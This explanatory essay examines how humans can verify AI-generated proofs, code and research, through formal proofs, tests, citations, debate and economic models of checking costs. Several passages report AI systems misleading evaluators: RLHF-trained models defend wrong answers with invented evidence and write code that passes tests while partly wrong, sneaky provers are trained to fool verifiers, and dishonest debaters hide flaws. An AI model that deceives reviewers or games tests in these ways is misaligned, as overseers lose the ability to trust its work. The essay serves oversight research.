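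Christiano objects that the same count applies to human authors, and would imply that almost everything people write to look like good research is persuasive but bad. He thinks this is partly true, but that counting proposals leaves out the key considerations, such as how well people can evaluate arguments. Wentworth replies that human authors have access to their own reasoning and can trust the process that led to a proposal as well as the finished text. The count alone can't settle the disagreement, because an AI's training makes it more likely to produce some promising proposals than others.

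Christiano agrees that when the check is short, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work. With longer checks, including informed critics who point out holes, he expects good work to quickly become easier, though this depends on the kind of work. Leike agrees with Wentworth that people will eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He thinks unaided reviewers would probably accept some bad ones, but he is more optimistic about reviewers who have AI help. He also considers accepting a bad proposal much worse than rejecting a good one, since the AI can generate more proposals to replace those rejected.

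In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct, and compared outputs from before and after RLHF. They used questions about long passages and programming problems, for which they knew the correct results. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. On the questions, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote code that passed the evaluators' own tests but was partly wrong.

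These results support Christiano's concession about short checks, but they don't test his prediction about longer ones. The models were small and are far behind current systems, so the figures are poor estimates of how often people misjudge today's models. The results do show that ordinary training on approval can make outputs harder to check, even when no one designs it to do so.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone judging a physics textbook, for example, can examine its claims or consider whether its writers are competent and careful. Reviewers often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work and not just to please. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so reviewers have to rely more on examining the output. He is more optimistic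 about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, where a result can fail even if it looks convincing, than about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it.

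## The view that outputs can be made easy to check

Wentworth's critics pointed out that a user who can't check an output can ask for one that is easier to check. On this view, the gap depends on both the task and what the producer provides with the result.

Computer scientists have long written programs that return evidence with each answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) surveys this work. Suppose a program reports that 18 is the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 198. A user can quickly see that 18 divides both, but not that nothing larger does. If the program adds that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, the user can check the equation with one line of arithmetic. It proves that 18 is the largest, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18 and so can't be larger than 18. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the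 4 and the 5.

Few AI outputs allow evidence this complete, and each of the main methods leaves the user something to check.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, and the AI then writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands such as "simplify both sides" or "argue by induction". Lean expands these commands into a complete argument with every inference spelled out. A small part of the software, called the kernel, then checks each inference against a fixed set of logical rules. It accepts the proof only if every inference follows them and the argument ends at the stated theorem.

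This is a bounded check, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. The kernel can reject a sound idea if the AI fails to write it out in full. It would pass an invalid proof only if the kernel itself had a fault, and users can reduce that risk by running a second checker that other people wrote. Lean also lets an author mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" or add an assumption as an extra axiom. Users should check for both, which they can do with a single command.

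Checking that the formal statement matches what the user meant takes more thought. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A careless version might state that for every such number there are two numbers that, if both are prime, add up to it. Lean would accept a very short proof of this version, but the proof would have no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. It could choose 4 and 4 every time, because 4 isn't prime and so the two numbers don't have to add up to the even number.

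People sometimes have an AI write the statement as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, took 50 of the 68 problem statements in one of its sets from an existing Google collection and had AI write the other 18 in Lean. It warns that these may contain errors, since its staff are not Lean experts.

The statement is easiest to check when experts have already written it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Lean's public library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), members of the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the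 statement and the proof within a day, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* suggested that reviewers could need weeks to examine the stated theorem and look for unfinished steps or added assumptions. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it.

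A proof can also pass Lean's check while proving less than its readers think. In October 2026 OpenAI said that one of its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of a prize problem about the mathematics behind particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's post on a Columbia University site, objects that the Lean code proves a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes. Settling that objection takes someone who knows the problem, since rerunning Lean would not help.

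### When the proof and the paper differ

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who took the Lean result as confirmation of the written proof would have accepted a wrong argument.

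The same researchers found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The Lean code is enough for readers who only want to know whether the theorem holds, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

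Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Wentworth's example, their argument concerns the hardest cases. A user can still compare one short theorem with its Lean version, which is much less work than comparing two long proofs.

Much of the extra effort falls on the producer. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 hours, about a fifth more, to formalise and verify it. Programmers can prove things about software in the same way, but they need a formal specification. It is easy to formalise the requirement that no two bookings share a room on the same night, but not the requirement that the booking page be easy to use.

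### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 372 families of related results from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Most took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

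A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. Lean's kernel would have rejected the invalid step. But this was a single error that spread to related work, so it gives little idea of how many other errors remain.

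The latest reports suggest slow progress with the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave October's figures at the end of November, with 42% formalised and three withdrawn, so OpenAI may have added proofs since. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries mainly about the proofs that Lean has not checked. One prominent result, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, had still not passed verification in late November, according to *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times article. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

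A manuscript without a Lean proof needs an expert reader, and some are hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague tried reading the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it as unintelligible. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

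Even if all 722 had Lean proofs, experts would still have to judge whether the results were new or important, which a proof checker can't do. When OpenAI published ten Lean-checked results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Tests that come with the code

Most software has no formal proof, but the AI can supply tests. It turns the request into a list of examples with expected results, and the user reads the list and corrects any mistakes. The AI then writes the code, and a computer runs every example as a test. This shows the user how the code behaves on those examples without reading the code. The user still has to judge whether the expected results are right and whether the examples cover the cases that matter.

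Suppose a hotel asks an AI to write a booking system, and the AI assumes that a stay from 3 to 5 May lasts three nights instead of two. One of the AI's tests will then check that this stay, at £100 a night, comes to £300. A hotel manager who read the test could spot the mistake in seconds. But if nobody reads the tests, they won't reveal the mistake, because the code is based on the same assumption and passes.

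In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) had 15 programmers try a workflow in which the AI proposed tests and the programmers said whether each one matched what they wanted. The programmers were significantly more likely to judge the AI's code correctly with the workflow than without it, and they reported less mental effort. The study was small, but it supports the idea that people can check a concrete example more easily than code.

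When one model writes both the code and the tests and nobody reads either, extra tests have a limited effect. Let s be the share of wrong programs whose tests contain the same misunderstanding, and let m be the chance that the tests miss any other error. The false-acceptance rate is then:

β = s + (1 − s)m

Suppose s is 30%, and each test independently has a 20% chance of catching an error of another kind. Five tests give a false-acceptance rate of about 53%, and 20 tests reduce it to about 31%. More tests from the same model cannot reduce it below 30%. The 3/n bound is falsely reassuring here too, since passing a test with the wrong expected result is not evidence that the code is right.

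The danger is greater when the AI writes its tests after the code. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared tests that language models wrote for correct and for faulty programs. On real-world examples, the tests written for faulty code were 47% worse at detecting bugs. The models apparently based some of the expected results on the code they were given. Giving them a plain-language description of what the program should do improved bug detection, which is a reason to derive tests from the request.

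Even so, a model's own tests are often better than none. In *CodeT* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had an OpenAI model write many programs and tests for each problem, then chose a program based on how far the programs and tests agreed. The chosen program was right 65.8% of the time on a standard set of short problems, up from 47.0% for the model's ordinary answers. The method works when the model's mistakes vary, because faulty programs and tests then seldom agree with one another.

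Asking someone else to write the tests helps to the extent that their misunderstandings differ from those of whoever wrote the code. People also share misunderstandings. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the errors had been independent.

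### Sources and explanations that point to evidence

For most written work, the nearest equivalent of a test is a citation. The AI cites a source for each claim, ideally the specific passage, and the user compares it with the claim. The user still has to judge whether the source is reliable and supports the claim.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Drawing the proposed route through a maze does this, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model's verdict on a loan application doesn't, because a person can see those words and still not know whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld use this to explain why so many experiments found that people with AI explanations did no better than the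 AI alone. They also think that most decisions aren't easy to verify, whatever the explanation.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treat checking as a choice people make by weighing effort against reward. They ran five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard to solve alone, people accepted wrong answers less often if an explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. Explanations that took more effort to follow helped less, and people checked more carefully when they stood to earn more. Because a maze route can be checked exactly, these studies show what happens when an explanation makes checking easy, but not how often explanations do so.

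Studies with language models mostly fit this account. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people used a model to answer factual questions. Adding supporting details made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, while adding sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar. People who read a model's explanation of whether a claim was true worked faster than people who read search passages, with similar accuracy overall, but they followed the explanation too readily when it was wrong.

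The form of the pointer also affects how long a check takes. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a model write reports from tables of data and link each figure to its source cell. Readers verified these reports about 20% faster. This modest saving applies to figures the model copied from a table the reader already trusts.

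The most obvious way a source can fail is by not supporting the claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) examined four AI search engines and found that about a quarter of the citations did not fully support their sentences. Those systems are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but it shows why counting citations isn't enough. Citations also don't help users find omissions, such as the people who had moved house and were missing from the survey.

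### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to write in a way that is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that included Leike, did this with grade-school maths problems. They used a strong model as the prover and a much smaller one as the verifier, and repeated these steps:

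1. They trained the verifier to predict whether a written solution was correct, using problems with known answers.
2. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that it accepted.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that it learned to resist the sneaky prover's tricks.

The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. The researchers then asked people to check solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. By contrast, training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check.

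These results partly address the problem found by Wen and colleagues, whose experiment showed that training on human approval made wrong outputs more convincing. The crucial difference is that Kirchner and colleagues knew the right answers and could reward correctness directly. Nobody has such answers for a strategy memo, and a developer without them might reward solutions that are merely convincing. Errors could then become harder to spot, as happened with the sneaky prover as its training continued. Training for both correctness and legibility also produced less accurate solutions than training for correctness alone.

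### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose debate, which uses two opposing AI systems instead of a single producer. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge who knows less than either system picks the winner. Because only one can win, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and his coauthors hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

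For example, one system might claim that a program never loses a booking, and the other might reply that two customers who confirm at the same moment will both reach line 212 before either booking is saved. The judge can't review the whole program but can look at line 212 or run that one case, and a single lost booking is enough to refute the claim.

Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity classes. A judge limited to polynomial time who reads one system's evidence can settle questions in NP. If two systems debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The result also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on the small questions that remain after the debate.

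Experiments with people have mostly used long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

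In both experiments, the judge mainly lacked facts that debaters could supply with a short quotation from the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate again did better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, as with maths and coding questions, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Someone checking a pull request can usually see all the code too, but has too little time or skill to follow it.

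### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even when the honest side is as capable as its opponent. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe this problem in *Debate update*, drawing partly on practice debates between people.

For example, a quick test can show that a 1,000-digit number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, and splits this into 100 smaller claims, each that a certain range contains no factor. If exactly one of these is false and nobody knows which, an honest opponent who has to pick one to attack has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Here the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut.

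The judge has no good policy for such cases. If the judge accepts long arguments unless the opponent finds the flaw, the judge will accept some flawed ones. But if the opponent only has to insist that there is a flaw somewhere, a dishonest opponent can get sound arguments rejected.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then chooses an estimate to challenge and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that smaller claim, and this repeats until the judge can settle what is left directly. A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails can't reliably tell which estimates are wrong, so hiding the flaw no longer gives it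 an advantage.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how well people would judge such debates. The most restrictive assumption is stability, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims not change the conclusion much. The argument about the 100 ranges is unstable. If the claims were independent and each had a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them held would be only 37%, but at 99.9% each it would be 90%. An honest prover with a sound argument like this could struggle to win, because the judge would need extremely precise estimates.

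A case that rests on several separate lines of evidence is more stable, because slightly weakening one of them has little effect on the whole. Debate may therefore work better for questions such as whether a company should enter a market than for long chains of deduction. A proof checker can examine every step of a deduction if someone can state the claim formally.

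## The view that reviewers' time and skill set the limit

Proofs, tests and debates can make an output easier to check, but a person usually still has to do some of the checking. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report and a manager needs one hour to check it. In a 40-hour week, the manager can keep up with ten analysts. If AI lets each analyst produce ten times as many reports, the manager can keep up with only one. The generation–verification gap hasn't changed, because checking a report still takes a tenth of the time a skilled person needs to write it without AI. But the manager's time now limits how many reports the company can safely use.

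### Two costs and the measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model of this limit. They place every task on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher position, i, means that the task is harder to automate. In the simpler version of the model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to check = w × t / S

K is the effective scale of AI, which grows with computing power and the knowledge AI systems can draw on. In the second formula, w is the wage, S is the reviewer's experience, and t is the feedback delay, the time before a mistake becomes apparent. This may be milliseconds for code that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues include the whole delay in the cost, even if the reading takes only an hour, because the reviewer is responsible for the outcome until the delay ends.

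A firm automates a task if AI can do it for less than the wage. It can afford to check a task if the check costs less than its verification budget, B. The measurability gap is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share the firm can afford to check.

For example, we can measure all costs in multiples of the wage, so that w = 1, and set B to 0.5. We can also set t equal to i, so that mistakes take longest to appear in the tasks that are hardest to automate.

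| | At the start (K = 0.4, S = 1) | AI's scale doubles (K = 0.8, S = 1) | Experience then falls by a fifth (K = 0.8, S = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth automating | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Affordable to check | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Measurability gap | −10 points | 30 points | 40 points |
| Worth automating but too expensive to check | 0% | 30% | 40% |

Doubling AI's scale doubles the share of tasks worth automating, but the share that the firm can both automate and check rises only from 40% to 50%. Checking a task at position 0.6 would cost 60% of the wage, which is less than paying someone to do the task but more than the firm will spend on a check.

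The measurability gap can understate how much work goes unchecked because it is the difference between two totals. If half of all tasks are worth automating and the firm can afford to check only the other half, the gap is zero even though nobody checks the automated work. Catalini and colleagues therefore treat the last row of the table as the source of the risk.

Hiring reviewers with more experience may not help. If one works four times as fast but earns eight times as much per hour, each check costs twice as much.

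The theoretical model's prediction that the measurability gap will widen depends on the assumptions that AI's scale can grow without limit and that checking depends on human experience and feedback delays. Tools that reveal mistakes sooner could change the result completely. In the second column, halving every delay would make every task affordable to check. The model also compares the cost of AI and the cost of checking with separate limits and never adds the two costs together. At position 0.48 in that column, AI costs 0.6 and the check costs 0.48, so the model counts the task as safely automated even though a person could do it for less than the combined cost.

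### Why firms use work they haven't checked

When a firm can't afford to check the AI's work on a task, whether it leaves the task to a person depends on how much of the harm from errors it bears. At position 0.6 in the second column, AI costs 0.75, a quarter less than the wage. Suppose errors in the unchecked work do harm worth 1.0 on average, and the firm bears a fifth of that. The firm gains 0.05 by using the work unchecked, but the firm and everyone else together lose 0.75. If the firm bore half of the harm, it would give the task to a person.

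Huang and colleagues found the same conflict between a worker and an employer. Delayed feedback makes the conflict worse, because unchecked work can pass automated tests, meet targets and bring in revenue long before a fault appears. A firm that waits for work to be checked may also lose business to competitors that don't.

Catalini and colleagues suggest making firms liable for more of the harm, or requiring insurance, so that firms are willing to pay more for checks. Raising B from 0.5 to 0.7 in the second column would cut the unchecked share from 30% to 10%. Some of that share is acceptable, because skipping a check is reasonable when a missed error does little harm.

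### Checking each paper separately

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, applies a similar argument to research. Peer review can filter out unreliable papers only while reviewers can manage the total effort of checking them. Better writing tools let one author produce many more papers, and reviewers still have to check each one, even with better methods. In October 2025 the preprint site arXiv began requiring computer science survey articles to pass peer review before submission, because AI had made them so quick to write.

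Several people may also have to check the same paper. Each careful reader has to reconstruct from the prose how the claims, evidence and assumptions fit together, although the author has already worked this out. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. If a blueprint took an author 20 hours to make and saved each of 30 readers an hour, it would save ten hours overall. Ma has built only a prototype, so the real savings are unknown.

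Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem. Even if the best systems became reliable, paper mills, which sell papers to people who need publications, could keep using worse ones. This is a good reason to expect more bad papers, but not every paper needs a full check. Readers can ignore most papers and check only those they plan to rely on. Editors have less choice because they have to decide what to do with every submission.

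### Polished prose as a sign of effort

Reviewers could once treat polished prose as some evidence of careful research, because writing a fluent, well-organised paper took expertise and a lot of time. The opinion piece *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that this is no longer true, because AI lets anyone produce competent academic prose.

To see what reviewers lose, suppose that 50 of 100 papers are sound. Before AI, 45 of the sound papers and 15 of the others are well written. An editor who considers only well-written papers reads 60 and finds 45 sound ones, or 75%. If AI makes all 100 well written, the editor has to read them all to find 50 sound ones. The editor then reads 50% more papers for each sound one, even though nobody has submitted more papers or done worse research.

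The old shortcut was also unfair to good researchers who wrote badly, perhaps because they were working in a second language. In the example, it excluded five sound papers that the editor now reads.

### Whether using AI weakens the skill to check

Without a bounded check, a reviewer needs much the same competence as the producer. Osano points out that people have usually built that competence by doing such work themselves, so handing the work to AI too early could leave them unable to judge the results. Osano recommends that students learn to do a kind of work before they delegate it, and delegate only what they can check independently.

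Calculators raised similar fears, but mathematical ability did not collapse. Osano attributes this to students learning the basics first and still having to build models and write proofs themselves, which calculators couldn't do. AI, however, can offer a plausible answer at every level. But Osano leaves open whether students have to do the work by hand or whether universities have just taught mathematics that way.

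Catalini and colleagues describe a similar problem at work, which they call the "missing junior loop". Firms use AI for the routine tasks that once trained junior staff, and later have fewer experienced people to check the AI. In their model, experience settles at:

S = (time on routine work + time on deliberate practice) / rate at which experience fades

If people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and experience fades at a rate of 0.5, S is 1. If AI takes over a quarter of the routine work, S falls to 0.8, as in the last column of the table. Doubling practice time to 20% would keep S at 1. The formula makes the strong assumption that people learn nothing from reviewing AI's work.

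Experiments suggest that people learn less from reviewing work than from doing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

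The largest difference was on debugging questions, which test the skill closest to checking. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which plausibly explains the difference.

Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write code and then asked questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the differences may be due more to who was in each group than to how they used the assistant.

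In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game and randomly gave each either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent group's games met more of the requirements, but those students scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. They could review every edit before accepting it, and those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. The agent group did slightly better when students later had to extend their games without the agent, apparently because they started with better code.

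*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 55 students working with and without AI. Straight afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. This is weaker evidence about checking, because someone who has forgotten a line may still be able to spot a mistake in it.

Studies of learning more generally give mixed results. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, some of nearly 1,000 school students had unrestricted access to GPT-4. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports that access improved their practice results by 48%, but that they scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers did not have the same negative effect. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment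 by Contractor and Reyes in which AI raised 211 people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among people who had used the AI to explain concepts.

These experiments show what can happen when people learn something new with AI, but there is less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have. In the best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI to help detect them. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. The result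 is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish that AI caused a loss of skill.

Warning people about AI's mistakes won't give them the skill to find and fix those mistakes. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that programmers at every experience level knew AI-written code could have problems, but their ability to evaluate and debug it depended strongly on experience.

### Specialists, samples and help from AI

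One reply is that reviewers can specialise. A firm can send each part of an output to someone who knows that area, and people who check many similar outputs get faster. This assumes that the parts can be checked separately, but a booking system may lose a booking because two parts that each work correctly interact badly. The firm also needs enough specialists and a way to identify them. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, Yao (2026) points out that programmers with very different skills can produce the same AI-assisted work. A firm may therefore have to test people without AI to find out who can check its output.

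Kostakos proposes dividing peer review between people and AI. People would read a 1,500-word brief and judge whether the research is worthwhile, and AI would check an appendix of any length by rerunning the code and statistics. This works if rerunning the analysis would expose the important errors. A survey that left out people who had moved house would pass, because rerunning the statistics would give the same results as the paper.

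Reviewers can also check a sample. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer who checks 300 at random will find about six errors and leave about 194. Sampling therefore helps estimate how often the AI errs but removes few of the errors. It is most useful when the user can reject the whole batch or fix a shared cause, and when no single missed error would be disastrous. Checking the riskiest outputs first can work better if reviewers can tell which those are.

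AI reviewers could reduce the effort of checking work as fast as AI reduces the effort of producing it. This assumes that the reviewing AI doesn't share the blind spots of the AI that produced the work. Catalini and colleagues warn that if it does, firms will count more work as checked while the same errors get through.

A very good AI checker can leave people less prepared to catch errors when it fails. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much practice its staff should get. With a weak checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a much better checker, the organisation catches 99.3% while the checker works, but it stops routine practice and catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. Staff could raise that to 50.6% by accepting a false-alarm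 rate of 20% instead of 5%. These figures depend on values chosen for the model rather than estimated from data. In the model, the better checker still lowers the organisation's expected costs, so letting skills decline can be a reasonable choice unless the organisation has to be able to catch errors during a failure.

Some industries already require practice. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, and nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Gan and Gan think organisations should also measure how many errors their reviewers catch without the automated checker. A software company could do this by planting faults in code and asking its reviewers to find them unaided.

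## How often people catch errors in AI-written code

Since the 1970s, researchers have planted faults in code and asked programmers to find them. Their results are relevant to the first disagreement among the views above, which is about how much a competent reader misses. Leike's principle holds for programming if readers catch nearly every fault in a tenth of the time it took to write the code, but a low review ratio is much less useful if they miss half the faults and still feel satisfied.

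### Reading speed and detection before AI

In one of the earliest experiments, *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections* (1978), Glenford Myers gave 59 experienced professionals a short program with 15 known errors. Some ran the program and others read it in teams. On average they found about a third of the errors, and reading worked about as well as running the program. Individual results varied greatly. The most effective approach was for two people to search separately and pool what they found.

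In Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987), 74 participants, 32 of them professionals, did better, finding roughly half of the faults in programs of a few hundred lines. Professionals who read the code found more faults than those who ran tests. Code readers also gave the most accurate estimates of the share of faults they had found, which helps in deciding when to stop looking.

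Even if a reader catches half of all faults, the chance that a faulty program passes review depends on how many faults it contains. Suppose a program contains four faults, and the reader has a 50% chance of spotting each one, independently of the others. The chance of missing all four is about 6%, so the program nearly always goes back to its author. The chance of finding all four is also about 6%, so the corrected version nearly always still contains a fault. The same reader is more likely to pass that version because it has fewer faults to spot.

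How many errors reviewers catch also depends on how fast they read. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), Kemerer and Paulk analysed records of several hundred programs whose authors had reviewed their own work. Those who read at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of their defects, and speed still mattered after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. Recommended speeds vary. Michael Fagan, who developed formal code inspection at IBM in the 1970s, planned for roughly 100 to 150 lines an hour. A 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, by a company that sells review software, put the limit at 300 to 500. Someone who approves a 400-line change after ten minutes is reading at 2,400 lines an hour, 12 times Kemerer and Paulk's rate.

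### Experiments with AI-written code

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) measured how well people find bugs in AI-written code, as a baseline for CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors, whom OpenAI paid to review code and considered qualified, looked for them. The reviewers caught only about 25% of the bugs, far fewer than CriticGPT did, according to IEEE Spectrum's report on the work.

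That is worse than the older results, but the two aren't closely comparable. The people who inserted the bugs tried to make them hard to find, and bugs that people add to working code may differ from those a model produces on its own. The reviewers were also reading unfamiliar code that they would never have to maintain. So 25% is plausible for difficult bugs but a poor estimate for all of a model's mistakes.

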